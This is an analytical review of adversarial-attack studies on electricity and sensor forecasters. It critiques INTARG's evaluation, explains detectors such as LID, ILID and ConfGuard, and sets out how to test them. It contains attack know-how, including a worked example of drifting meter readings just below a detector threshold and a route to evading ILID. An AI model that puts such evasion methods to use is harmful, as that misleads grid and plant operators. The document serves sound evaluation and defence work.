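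| FGSM | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.130 | 1.88 | 0.228 | 0.362 |
| FGSM | 0.15 | 0.257 | 0.161 | 1.60 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| BIM | 0.05 | 0.241 | 0.100 | 2.41 | 0.232 | 0.261 |
| BIM | 0.10 | 0.268 | 0.140 | 1.91 | 0.261 | 0.312 |
| BIM | 0.15 | 0.289 | 0.177 | 1.63 | 0.266 | 0.329 |
| NI-FGSM | 0.05 | 0.242 | 0.104 | 2.33 | 0.231 | 0.244 |
| NI-FGSM | 0.10 | 0.269 | 0.141 | 1.91 | 0.244 | 0.300 |
| NI-FGSM | 0.15 | 0.290 | 0.179 | 1.62 | 0.252 | 0.329 |

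INTARG has the higher RMSE and the lower F1 score in all 18 comparisons. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues write in their summary that the framework can increase the prediction error by up to 2.42 times. This is the ratio for BIM at the smallest budget on Pecan Street, though the rounded values give 2.41. It compares one attack with another, but a reader could easily take it as a comparison with clean forecasts. The paper gives no clean RMSE for either dataset.

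The F1 scores are harder to interpret, partly because F1 depends on the share of inputs that the attacker alters. On Pecan Street, INTARG's advantage is small at the lowest budget, for example an F1 of 0.231 against 0.244 for NI-FGSM. On the household data, the detector did worse against the baseline's FGSM attack as the budget grew, although larger changes should be easier to detect. The choice of which time steps to attack could also affect these scores, since a perturbed reading may stand out less during a peak than during a quiet night.

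### Wide intervals usually mean low confidence

INTARG's trigger attacks when the prediction intervals are wide, which is when the forecaster is least confident, although Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe the method as attacking when the forecaster is most confident. They correctly explain that the intervals widen in volatile periods and narrow in stable ones, but when they introduce the trigger, they write that "larger widths indicate higher confidence". This is wrong under any ordinary reading of a prediction interval, and it conflicts with the method they cite, since Romano and colleagues treat the interval's length as a measure of uncertainty.

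The error seems to be in the description, not the experiments. In a plot covering 10,000 minutes (about a week), attacks occur where the interval width exceeds the threshold, and many fall at peaks in demand, where quantile intervals can be expected to widen. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction in enhancing day-ahead electricity price forecasts* (2025) reports that intervals from quantile regression widened when the expected load or generation was higher, while those from two other methods stayed nearly constant.

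If wide intervals mark forecasts that are likely to be wrong, the steps INTARG chooses will have large errors even before the attack. Most of the evidence on clean data suggests that wide intervals do mark such forecasts. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, measured the link on 18 tabular datasets. Among inputs whose intervals contained the true value, they compared a random input with above-median error to a random input from the rest. The input with the larger error had the wider interval about 72% of the time. Part of this link is built into their model, which always places its point forecast inside the interval, so a narrow interval that contains the true value rules out a large error. INTARG's CNN makes its forecast separately from the interval, so the link could be weaker there.

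Two of the methods compared in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting* (Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues, 2026) withheld forecasts for the series with the widest intervals. On 24 datasets, the average squared error of the remaining forecasts fell as they withheld more series. But these methods ranked whole series, whereas INTARG ranks moments within one series.

Wider intervals do not always come with larger errors. In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026), withholding the 40% of monthly tourism forecasts with the widest intervals raised the average percentage error of the rest from 0.288 to 0.325 for one forecaster. Withholding forecasts at random left the error almost unchanged. The paper's intervals came from the spread of recent errors instead of quantile regression, and a percentage error gives no extra weight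 to peaks, so the result may not carry over to household power. Still, interval widths alone are not enough to infer the clean error at the steps INTARG selects.

Attacking at wide intervals could still be a good strategy for an attacker who wants to maximize RMSE and knows which way to push the forecast. As the previous section showed, the same shift in that direction adds more squared error where the clean error is larger.

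### An attack of size zero

Suppose that 10% of time steps have a clean RMSE of 0.22 and the other 90% have a clean RMSE of 0.05, and that the widest intervals identify the first group perfectly. An "attacker" now selects those steps and changes nothing. The RMSE on the selected steps is 0.22. The baseline selects 10% of steps at random, also changes nothing, and on average gets:

√(0.1 × 0.22² + 0.9 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.084

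Without any attack, the ratio is 2.6, which is larger than any in the two results tables. A ratio of 2.42 could therefore occur even if the trigger adds no harm.

The tables contain another hint that selection explains much of the gap. In five of the six series of results, the ratio between INTARG and the baseline is highest at the smallest budget and falls as the budget grows. If good timing multiplied the effect of a perturbation, the ratio should grow with the budget, because the perturbation would account for more of the error. A large difference in clean error would make the ratio fall, because that difference matters most when the perturbation is small.

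For each attack, a straight line through the RMSE values at the three budgets gives a crude estimate of the RMSE at a budget of zero. These estimates are extrapolated from the published tables, and Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues do not report them.

| Dataset and attack | INTARG's steps, ε = 0 | Baseline's steps, ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Household, FGSM | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Household, BIM | 0.26 | 0.05 |
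| Household, NI-FGSM | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Pecan Street, FGSM | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Pecan Street, BIM | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Pecan Street, NI-FGSM | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The clean error does not depend on which attack follows, so the three rows for each dataset should agree. They nearly do for INTARG's steps, and also for the baseline's, except with NI-FGSM on the household data. On that data, at a budget of 0.05, the baseline's RMSE was 0.262 with NI-FGSM and 0.129 with BIM, whereas on Pecan Street the RMSEs for the two attacks differed by only 0.004. NI-FGSM may have had different settings in the household run, or the error may rise steeply at budgets below 0.05, in which case a straight line gives a poor estimate of the clean error.

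RMSE may not grow linearly with the budget. If squared error grows with the square of the budget, the household FGSM rows imply an RMSE at zero budget of about 0.25 for INTARG's steps and 0.09 for the baseline's. Under either assumption, with no attack, the steps INTARG picks would have at least two and a half times the RMSE of the baseline's steps, which is enough to account for the whole reported advantage.

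### How much the perturbation adds

The tables still allow one comparison without the clean error. Both strategies ran at budgets of 0.05 and 0.15, so subtracting the MSE at the smaller budget from the MSE at the larger one cancels the clean error. The table gives this increase in MSE, multiplied by 1,000.

| Dataset and attack | INTARG's steps | Baseline's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Household, FGSM | 24 | 42 |
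| Household, BIM | 18 | 66 |
| Household, NI-FGSM | 67 | 52 |
| Pecan Street, FGSM | 13 | 16 |
| Pecan Street, BIM | 25 | 21 |
| Pecan Street, NI-FGSM | 26 | 21 |

The extra budget did more harm at INTARG's steps in three cases and less in the other three. If the forecaster responded equally strongly to perturbations at all steps, an attacker guessing the direction would add about the same squared error under both strategies, and an attacker who knew the direction would add more at INTARG's steps. The household results for FGSM and BIM are well below both expectations, so the CNN may have responded less at the steps with wide intervals. This comparison excludes the harm from the first 0.05 of the budget, where timing might have helped more.

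The experiments do support some narrower conclusions. An attacker can use a rolling quantile to choose roughly one step in ten as data arrive, without knowing the future distribution of widths. The attacked forecasts at those steps are badly wrong, with an RMSE between 23% and 39% of the range in the initial buffer, and a larger budget makes them worse under all three attacks. Many of these steps fall at demand peaks, where, as Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues point out, a bad forecast can have a larger operational impact, so an operator might reasonably care about them even if the attack adds no more error there than elsewhere. But RMSE gives peaks no extra weight, so showing a larger operational impact would require measuring it separately.

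### Details that a reproduction has to settle

One of the two gaps mentioned earlier is the reference value used to compute the gradient. It is unlikely to be the model's own clean forecast, because FGSM would then leave the readings unchanged, and the baseline's FGSM error doubles between the smallest and largest budgets on the household data. The experiments probably used the true next value. If so, the attack chooses its timing online but computes its direction from a value that a real attacker would not yet have, so a real attacker would do less harm.

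It is also unclear which readings in the window the attacker changes. A tester should first try changing only the newest reading, since that matches the live setting INTARG is meant for, although the attack will probably be much weaker.

When each row holds several measurements, an attack can also make them contradict one another. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, subtracting the three sub-meter readings from the household's total gives the energy used by all other equipment, which cannot be negative. A draw of 0.6 kW amounts to 10 watt-hours in a minute. If the sub-meters account for 9 of these and the attacker lowers the total by 0.3 kW, the row shows 5 watt-hours for the whole house and 9 for part of it, so a simple subtraction would expose the attack. Anyone who perturbs all the columns should therefore count only the rows that remain physically possible.

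Reproducing the results also requires the buffer size, the window length, the intended coverage, the number of steps in the iterative attacks and the rule for choosing the baseline's time steps. The description includes none of these, nor any measure of how much the results vary between training runs.

### The control run

The missing experiment is to compute the RMSE of the same forecaster on the same two sets of time steps, INTARG's and the baseline's, with the perturbation budget set to zero. This takes little computation because it needs no gradients and the system has already made the forecasts. For each set, the tester can then subtract the clean squared error from the attacked squared error to find how much error the perturbation added.

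Either answer is possible. The table combines the household FGSM results at a budget of 0.05 (0.253 for INTARG and 0.117 for the baseline) with two guesses at the clean RMSE, the first from the zero-size example and the second from the straight-line extrapolation.

| Clean RMSE, INTARG's steps | Clean RMSE, baseline's steps | Squared error added, INTARG | Squared error added, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
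| 0.22 | 0.084 | 0.0156 | 0.0066 |
| 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.0064 | 0.0101 |

If the first guess is right, the perturbation adds more than twice as much squared error at INTARG's steps as at the baseline's, so the timing works. If the second is right, it adds less. The guesses differ by only about 0.02 in each clean RMSE, so the published tables can't replace the measurement.

The control would be more informative if it also tested two other sets of steps, the 10% with the narrowest intervals and the 10% with the highest forecasts. INTARG would attack the first set if it worked as described. Quantile intervals tend to widen with demand, so a trigger based on the forecast alone might select nearly the same steps as INTARG does now. If that trigger adds as much error, the attacker does not need the intervals, and an operator would gain little protection by keeping them private.

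## Measuring how much harm an attack does

INTARG's results are hard to interpret because the published tables don't report the clean error (the forecaster's error without an attack) for the attacked steps. A sound test includes that measurement and several others, all planned in advance and made on the same forecaster and stretch of data.

| Measurement | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
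| Clean error at the attacked steps | That the attack caused errors the forecaster would have made anyway |
| Random perturbation of the same size | That only a skilled attacker could do this damage, when any disturbance would |
| The same attack at random times | That good timing caused the harm, when the perturbation alone did |
| Equal attack rate and budget for every method | That one method is stronger, when it only changed more |
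| Error over all steps as well as the attacked ones | That damage to one forecast in ten is typical of the rest, or that the forecasts between attacks were unharmed |
| Several budgets | That a ranking of forecasters at one budget holds at every other |

Suppose a tester runs the household forecaster for 1,000 minutes. A trigger selects 100 of those minutes to attack, and the attack can change each reading by up to 0.1 kW. The RMSEs below are made-up figures in kW, and for simplicity each attack affects only one forecast.

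| Steps scored | Change to the readings | RMSE at those steps | RMSE over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger's choice | None | 0.60 | 0.350 |
| Trigger's choice | Random | 0.61 | 0.352 |
| Trigger's choice | Attack | 0.66 | 0.361 |
| 100 random steps | None | 0.35 | 0.350 |
| 100 random steps | Attack | 0.44 | 0.360 |

The attack adds 0.076 kW² to the MSE at the steps the trigger selects and 0.071 kW² at random steps, so the trigger's timing increases the added error by about 6%. Comparing only the errors under attack, 0.66 and 0.44 kW, would overstate the trigger's effect as 50%, because the forecaster's error is already larger at the trigger's steps without an attack. The choice of perturbation matters far more than the timing, since random changes add only 0.012 kW². Over all 1,000 minutes, the attack raises the RMSE by 3%.

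On a live stream, false readings stay in the input window after an attack, so the tester has to score the forecasts between attacks as well. The tester also needs to repeat the random runs, because a single draw may be unusually harmful or harmless.

### Noise of the same size

FGSM changes nearly every reading by the full ε, so the random noise it is compared with should raise or lower each reading by ε at random. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has a root-mean-square size of only 0.58ε, which would make the attack look more harmful relative to noise than it is. For an iterative attack that changes some readings by less than ε, the tester can keep the size of each change and randomise its sign.

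Results from Liu and colleagues show why comparing an attack with random noise is useful. When the language model Mistral forecast weather data, their attack raised the MAE by 9%, but noise raised it by 16%. When Time-LLM, another forecaster built on a language model, was tested on one electricity dataset, the attack raised the MAE more than noise did (23% against 14%), but noise raised the MSE more (15% against 11%).

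Random noise can also show that an attack is too weak. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, recommends running a random search as a check. If the search finds damaging inputs that the standard attack missed, the attack needs improving.

### A curve over several budgets

Suppose one forecaster has a clean RMSE of 0.30 kW and an attack can shift its forecasts by four times the budget. Another has a clean RMSE of 0.40 kW, but the attack can shift its forecasts by only twice the budget. If the attacker guesses the direction, the first forecaster is more accurate at a budget of 0.05 kW, with an RMSE of 0.36 kW against 0.41 kW. At a budget of 0.15 kW it is less accurate, with an RMSE of 0.67 kW against 0.50 kW. Testing at only one of these budgets would not reveal that the ranking reverses.

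The ranking of defences for image classifiers can change with the attack budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) re-ranked published defences at budgets other than the standard one. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places under one norm, and on ImageNet all ten models moved by at least two places under another.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget and extending the curve until the attack always succeeds. A forecaster has no such end point, so a reasonable substitute is the budget at which its forecasts become worse than repeating the last reading, since an operator would then be better off without the model.

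The curve also helps reveal faulty attacks. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the worst possible harm cannot fall as the budget grows. Zhang and colleagues found that their targeted attacks sometimes ended further from the target at large budgets, which they attributed to oversteering. The fault lies in the attack's search for a perturbation, since using less of the budget would have avoided the problem.

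One way to reduce such failures is to run several attacks on each input and keep the most damaging result, which Scionis and colleagues call the attack frontier. This would have revealed TimeMoE's vulnerability to SimBA, which PGD missed. For a forecaster, such a test is clairvoyant because picking the most damaging result requires the true future value.

### Budgets in different units

Studies of forecasters define ε in at least six ways, so the same value can allow very different changes. The table shows the largest change each definition allows to a low reading and to a high one, using a value of ε from the study named. The example is a home whose load ranges from 0 to 8 kW, with a mean of 1 kW and a standard deviation of 1 kW.

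| Rule | Study | Reading of 0.8 kW | Reading of 6.4 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the range | Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues | 0.40 kW | 0.40 kW |
| 10% of each value | Su and colleagues | 0.08 kW | 0.64 kW |
| 10% of the peak | Miermont and colleagues | 0.80 kW | 0.80 kW |
| 2% of the mean | Liu and colleagues | 0.02 kW | 0.02 kW |

The low reading is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.05 lets the attacker change it by half its value, while the 10% rule allows a change of only 0.01. For readings above 4 kW, the 10% rule allows the larger change. Neither rule is therefore stricter for all readings, and no single factor converts one into the other.

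Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the input window, which has squared units. If the window's standard deviation is 0.5 kW, an ε of 0.5 allows changes of up to 0.125 kW. If the same data are recorded in watts, the same ε allows changes of up to 125,000 watts, or 125 kW. The rule therefore makes sense only for data on a standard scale, and anyone reusing it should check what the code does.

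A tester can avoid most of this confusion by stating the largest change in physical units and comparing it with the meter's ordinary error. The tester should also state how many readings were altered, since changing one reading by 0.4 kW is a much weaker attack than changing 60 readings by that amount.

### When the clean error is tiny

Percentage increases have a similar problem. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the attack raised TimeGPT's MSE from 0.004 to 0.006 on weather data, an increase of 50%, and from 1.890 to 1.918 on Istanbul traffic, an increase of 1.5%. The weather result looks much worse, although the forecasts remained very close to the truth. The 50% figure is also imprecise because the errors are rounded to three decimals, so the true increase could be anywhere from 22% to 86%.

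RED, the ratio that Zhang and colleagues use, has the same weakness, so they plot absolute errors alongside it. The ratio can also make a bad forecaster look robust. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks usually had a larger relative effect on short-term forecasts than on long-term ones, and suggest this may be because long-term forecasts are already less accurate. A tester should therefore report the clean error, the attacked error and the difference between them, in the units the operator uses.

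### Equal errors, unequal costs

Even from an absolute error, an operator cannot work out what the attack would cost. Suppose a factory needs 2 MWh of electricity, can use at most 1 MWh in any hour, and buys in the two hours with the lowest forecast prices. Both forecasts below miss every price by €30.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | RMSE | Hours chosen | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
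| True price (€/MWh) | 40 | 50 | 80 | 90 | | | |
| Forecast A | 70 | 80 | 110 | 120 | 30 | 1 and 2 | €90 |
| Forecast B | 70 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 3 and 4 | €170 |

Forecasts A and B have the same RMSE, but A adds nothing to the factory's bill because it still predicts the lowest prices for the cheap hours, while B nearly doubles the bill.

*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) found the same effect in a larger simulation. Demand response here means moving production to hours when electricity is cheap. A CNN forecast the next day's 24 hourly prices on the German market from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of demand, wind and solar output. An optimiser then scheduled production to minimise the forecast cost, and Kortmann and Cramer calculated what the schedule would cost at the true prices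 for November 2024.

One study compared two BIM attacks on a price forecaster. The untargeted attack pushed the forecast as far as possible from its clean value. The "mirror" attack tried to flip the day's price pattern around its mean, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The untargeted attack moved the forecasts two to three times as far, by both MSE and MAE, but the mirror attack cost a simulated factory more. At the largest attack budget, half a standard deviation, the factory kept more than 70% of its savings under the untargeted attack and none under the mirror attack.

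Kortmann and Cramer explain that the untargeted attack tends to shift all prices up or down together. When a plant must use a fixed amount of energy each day, adding €30 to every price adds the same sum to the cost of every schedule, so the cheapest schedule does not change.

They also modelled four real industrial processes. The table shows how much each saved in the month by shifting production, and how much the mirror attack added to its bill.

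| Process | Savings without attack | Added cost, ε = 0.1 | Added cost, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

At ε = 0.1, every process kept more than 90% of its savings. Judging from plots of the altered inputs, Kortmann and Cramer treat this value of ε as the largest attack that a person might overlook. An automatic detector could be stricter or more lenient. The savings aren't guaranteed to stay above 90%, because the mirror pattern is a rule of thumb and they expect that an attack designed around the scheduling problem could reduce the savings further.

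The harm also depends on the month. In a repeat of the test across 2024 with a flexible plant, the plant still made savings even under the largest attack in summer, when solar power gives daily prices a strong shape that is hard to invert. In winter, its savings fell to around zero.

### A small error at the wrong moment

In other systems, an error does harm only when it crosses a physical limit. After a blackout, operators reconnect a local network in stages and use load forecasts to plan the power each stage will need. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) divides a standard test network with 123 connection points into four islands and simulates an attack on those load forecasts.

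Chao and colleagues attacked forecasters that took 72 hours of load, weather and time data. The attacker could alter only the weather data and, at each step of the attack, changed the few values with the largest gradients. The researchers used the attacked forecasts at seven points to plan the restoration, then calculated whether the plan would work under the true loads.

| Island | Fewest altered values that caused a failure | Stage that failed | Load left without power |
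|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | None | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 81.0% |

The size of the forecast error does not explain these results, because an island has much less room for error at later stages. At stage 1, the units that balance an island can use their full capacity, but from stage 2 onwards they are limited by how quickly they can change output. In a run with eight altered values, the stage 1 forecast for island 4 was 648 kW and the actual value was 669 kW, an error of 21 kW that the island's generators absorbed. At stage 2 the forecast was 2,822 kW and the actual value was 2,844 kW, and this 22 kW error made the restoration fail. On islands 2 and 3, errors of 9 and 6 kW were enough to stop stage 3.

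Chao and colleagues assume that the clean forecasts are accurate, so their test lacks an important control. An error of 22 kW is 0.8% of the load at that stage, and an ordinary forecast could easily be off by more, so the plan might fail even without an attacker. Testing the plan with the forecaster's own clean errors, and with random errors of the same size, would show whether the problem is a weakness in the forecaster or too little slack in the plan.

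The counts of altered values may also be too low. The published algorithm chooses the most sensitive values again at every step and keeps its earlier changes, so an attack limited to four values per step could alter more than four in total.

The Restoration Impact Index divides the share of load left without power by the number of altered values. On island 4, a PGD attack with 72 altered values left 86.3% of the load without power, more than the sparse attack did, but its score was 17 times lower. The index mostly measures an attack's efficiency, so the unrestored load is a better measure of damage for operators.

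When a forecast feeds an automatic decision, a tester can make that decision with both the clean and the attacked forecast and compare the outcomes. Where this is impractical, a good substitute is to score the forecasts with the operator's cost function, as Miermont and colleagues did for mobile networks.

### Scenario tests and worst-case search

Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, question whether adversarial perturbations are the right test, calling them "mathematical objects without physical meaning". They argue that real failures have causes and unfold over time. In 2021, Winter Storm Uri brought Texas a combination of record heating demand, frozen power plants and sensor outages. Neither random noise nor a bounded perturbation represents such a sequence.

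One proposal is to build each test case from a described event, such as a heat wave with a stated peak and duration, or a sensor that drifts by a stated amount each hour. An expert should recognise every parameter, and the tester should be able to combine events and make them gradually more severe. The results should list the error for each scenario instead of one average. Under this proposal, tests should also separate a change in the world from a fault in measuring it. A heat wave changes both the readings and the demand that follows, whereas a faulty sensor changes only the readings.

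Zhao and colleagues answer three objections. They argue that larger models trained on more history will not solve the problem, because the next disaster may not resemble any past one. Real events are too rare to test on alone, so they consider synthetic events acceptable if these preserve the structure of real ones. They add that a benchmark can hold back some combinations in case developers tune their models to the published scenarios.

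The paper has no experiments, but *FinStressTS* (2026) is a working example of the general approach. It generates artificial financial series with chosen properties, such as long memory or a weak signal, and reports each forecaster's error by scenario. In each of eight scenarios, a simple linear model was the most accurate of 11 forecasters. Averaging the errors across scenarios would also have put a linear model first, but would have hidden how much they varied. PatchTST's error, for example, ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 of the series' average size.

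Many published attacks can fairly be criticised for lacking physical meaning. Su and colleagues call attacks that give one reading several false values physically unrealisable. A tester can correct this fault in the attacks. Kortmann and Cramer, for example, removed solar output at night and negative wind power from their perturbations. A consistent series of false meter readings is physically meaningful even if it doesn't imitate the weather, because someone with access to the data feed could write it there.

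Worst-case search can also find failures that nobody thought to include in a list of scenarios. For a linear forecaster with 60 inputs of equal weight, only about one in 7,400 random patterns of raised and lowered readings would move the forecast at least half as far as a single step of FGSM does. A list of plausible events is unlikely to include a pattern that depends on the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues' objection to relying on past disasters also applies to scenario lists, because the next failure may not be on the list.

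The two kinds of test, with sensor faults and with deliberate attacks, overlap more than the dispute suggests. A sensor drift of up to 0.1 kW is one of the perturbations allowed by a 0.1 kW attack budget, so it cannot do more harm than the worst of them. A reliable upper limit on that worst-case harm would therefore cover every fault within the budget. A gradient attack gives only a lower limit, because a better search might find a more harmful perturbation. It proves that at least one harmful input exists within the budget, but it doesn't show how likely that input is to occur without an attacker.

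A heat wave changes the inputs by more than any small perturbation budget allows, and it changes the true values too, so only a scenario test can measure the forecaster's error during one. An operator who can estimate how often heat waves happen can turn that error into an expected cost, which an attack test cannot provide. A tester can also combine the two methods by describing a fault in physical terms, such as a drifting sensor, and searching for the start time, direction and speed of drift that do the most damage.

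## Detecting altered inputs, and what prediction intervals are worth under attack

An operator may want to catch altered readings before the forecaster uses them. A detector must score each reading or window before the next reading arrives, and its false alarms must be rare enough that people keep responding to its alerts.

### Four detectors and what they compute

The detector that needs the least computation compares each new reading with the forecast already made for it, which takes one subtraction per step. The household detector with the 1.5 kW threshold works this way. Evening demand is harder to predict than night-time demand, so most of its false alarms would come at peaks. Dividing the difference between reading and forecast by the width of the prediction interval spreads the false alarms more evenly, but it lets an attacker alter readings the most without detection when intervals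 are wide, which is when INTARG attacks.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress normal windows into a few numbers and rebuild the windows from those numbers. The detector's score is the difference between a window and its reconstruction, and computing it takes about as long as one extra forecast. An autoencoder can flag an odd pattern even when the newest reading is plausible, but it can also flag a normal pattern that was missing from its training data, such as the first freezing evening of the winter.

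According to Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Time-Series Data* (Abdu-Aguye, Gomaa and colleagues, 2020) summarises each series with a few simple descriptors and applies outlier detection to them. This also takes little compute, because the outlier test runs on a few numbers instead of the whole window.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly an input gains neighbours as the search around it widens. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used it to separate altered images from normal ones, measuring distances between a network's internal responses to the images. If *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the distances to the *k* nearest normal examples, in rising order, the usual estimate is:

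LID(*x*) = −[ (1/*k*) Σ ln(*r*ᵢ / *r*ₖ) ]⁻¹

Four neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give an estimate of 1.7, while four at more similar distances of 0.30, 0.34, 0.37 and 0.40 give 7.6. An altered input tends to lie away from the cluster of normal inputs, so its neighbours are all about equally far away and the estimate is high. The detector is a classifier that learns from clean and attacked examples to tell them apart by their estimates.

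At each step, LID computes the distance to every stored example in every layer it uses. With 1,000 stored windows and a layer of 64 units, that takes 64,000 subtractions, which is trivial for minute-by-minute data. LID's accuracy is a bigger concern, because Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found it ineffective on images that the attacker had altered using a different model.

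### F1 depends on the attack rate

INTARG's low F1 scores come from an LID detector. The formula for F1 shows how much such a score depends on the attack rate. With recall *r* (the share of attacks caught), false-alarm rate *a* and attack rate ρ:

F1 = 2ρ*r* / (ρ + ρ*r* + (1 − ρ)*a*)

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 30%, and runs for 1,000 steps:

| Steps attacked | Caught | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
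|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 270 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 150 | 0.76 |

Five of INTARG's nine household F1 scores are below 0.18, the score a detector would get by raising an alarm at every step if the attack rate were 10%. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues write that the detector catches a large fraction of the attacks but flags many clean samples. If its recall was 0.8 and the attack rate was 10%, the F1 of 0.165 for FGSM at the smallest budget implies false alarms on 88% of clean steps, and the baseline's 0.369 implies 28%.

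In that case the low score reflects false alarms more than well-hidden attacks. The detector may be reacting to unusual periods, whether or not they were attacked. False readings may also stay in the look-back window after an attack, so that some windows counted as clean contain altered values. The score of 0.018 for NI-FGSM, however, does reflect missed attacks. At a 10% attack rate, a score that low is possible only if recall is 9% or less.

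A tester can avoid this ambiguity by reporting recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, since neither figure depends on the share of steps attacked. Even a 1% rate means about 14 false alarms a day on minute-by-minute data. Reporting both figures separately for peaks and quiet periods would show whether the detector is just recognising peaks.

### Comparing forecasts from parts of the window

*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* presents ILID, a detector of altered inputs for pretrained forecasters that accept inputs of any length. ILID splits an input window into several shorter ones, for example the odd-numbered and even-numbered readings, and makes a forecast from each. On clean data these forecasts usually have similar shapes. An attacker who tuned a perturbation to the full window has no control over its effect on the shorter ones, so the forecasts diverge. ILID raises an alarm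 when their average correlation falls below a threshold set on clean data.

The tests covered three energy datasets. DGA is the two-query attack by Liu and colleagues.

| Forecaster and data | Attack | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT, transformer temperature | DGA | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| TimeGPT, Romanian electricity use | DGA | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| TimesFM, Illinois electricity use | DGA | 3.9% | 1.0% |
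| TimesFM, Illinois electricity use | PGD | 3.9% | 1.0% |

The samples are small. The 1.5% in the first row is one false alarm in 66 clean windows, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. Catching more attacks also means more false alarms. With TimesFM on the transformer data, a stricter threshold cut missed attacks from 8.7% to 2.9% but raised false alarms from 1.9% to 5.8%. About a third of the missed attacks the paper lists had not increased the error.

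ILID needs two to four extra forecasts per window, which matters when the forecaster is a paid service. The TimeGPT plan in the study allowed 10,000 calls a month for $99. With one ordinary and three extra forecasts per step, hourly data would use 2,880 calls a month, but minute-by-minute data would use up the allowance in under two days.

### Attackers who know about the detector

These figures are for attackers who ignore the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) recommends also testing against an attacker who knows the detector completely. If the detector stops attackers who ignore it but fails against this one, the paper recommends a further test against an attacker who knows the detector's type but not its parameters. Otherwise, that test is not informative.

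*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. Attempting one is not enough to show that a defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them this way. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that such tests cannot be automated.

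None of the attacks in the adaptive-attacks section of *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* optimises against ILID. One test changes how the defender samples the window. Another alters only 40% of the readings, and ILID missed 1% of these attacks. An attacker who knew the method could add the forecasts from the thinner windows to the objective and push them all the same way. Correlation ignores the level of a forecast, so raising every forecast by the same amount would leave the score unchanged. The two distance measures the paper tries instead have the same weakness, because a shared shift does not change the distance between forecasts.

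### Staying just below the threshold

For a detector with score *s* and threshold τ, the adaptive attacker's problem is:

maximise | *f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*x*) | over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and *s*(*x* + δ) ≤ τ

The threshold limits the harm at each step but may not limit the total. For example, a forecaster might simply repeat the last reading, with an alarm for any reading more than 0.2 kW from its forecast. If the true draw is steady at 1.0 kW, an attacker can report 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and then 2.0 kW without triggering the alarm, because each false reading raises the next forecast by 0.2 kW. After five minutes, the forecast is twice the true draw.

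This works because the detector judges new readings against a reference that the attacker has influenced. ILID's optional moving threshold carries a similar risk, since it updates using every window that passes. A forecast built from separate data, such as the weather and the time of day, would be harder for the attacker to influence.

### ConfGuard's check on sensor data

In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tested detectors against both kinds of attacker on a sensor-regression task. A neural network reads 30 operating cycles of sensor data from a simulated jet engine and predicts how many cycles remain before failure, up to a cap of 125. ConfGuard is part of a system in which a language model schedules maintenance, but its sensor check runs before that model and does not depend on it.

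ConfGuard checks each new prediction using the fact that remaining life never rises, and falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of operation. It takes the last 30 predictions that passed the check, adjusts each one for the time since it was made, and uses the median as its reference. It raises an alarm if the new prediction is too far from the reference, or if the lower end of the prediction interval is too far below zero. Each check takes 69 microseconds.

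Arunkumar and colleagues do not claim that the interval contains the true value during an attack. They rely only on its behaviour on clean data, which they have measured. The interval contributes little to detection because its width is constant, so testing its lower end amounts to testing the prediction itself. Detection depends mostly on the comparison with the engine's history.

The next table shows how often an attack made a healthy engine appear to need immediate maintenance. The fixed attack adds one precomputed pattern to every window. The adaptive attacker knows the defence and stays under its threshold if it has one.

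| Defence | Clean windows flagged | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | Not applicable |
| Training on attacked data | Not applicable | 3.7% | 48.5% |
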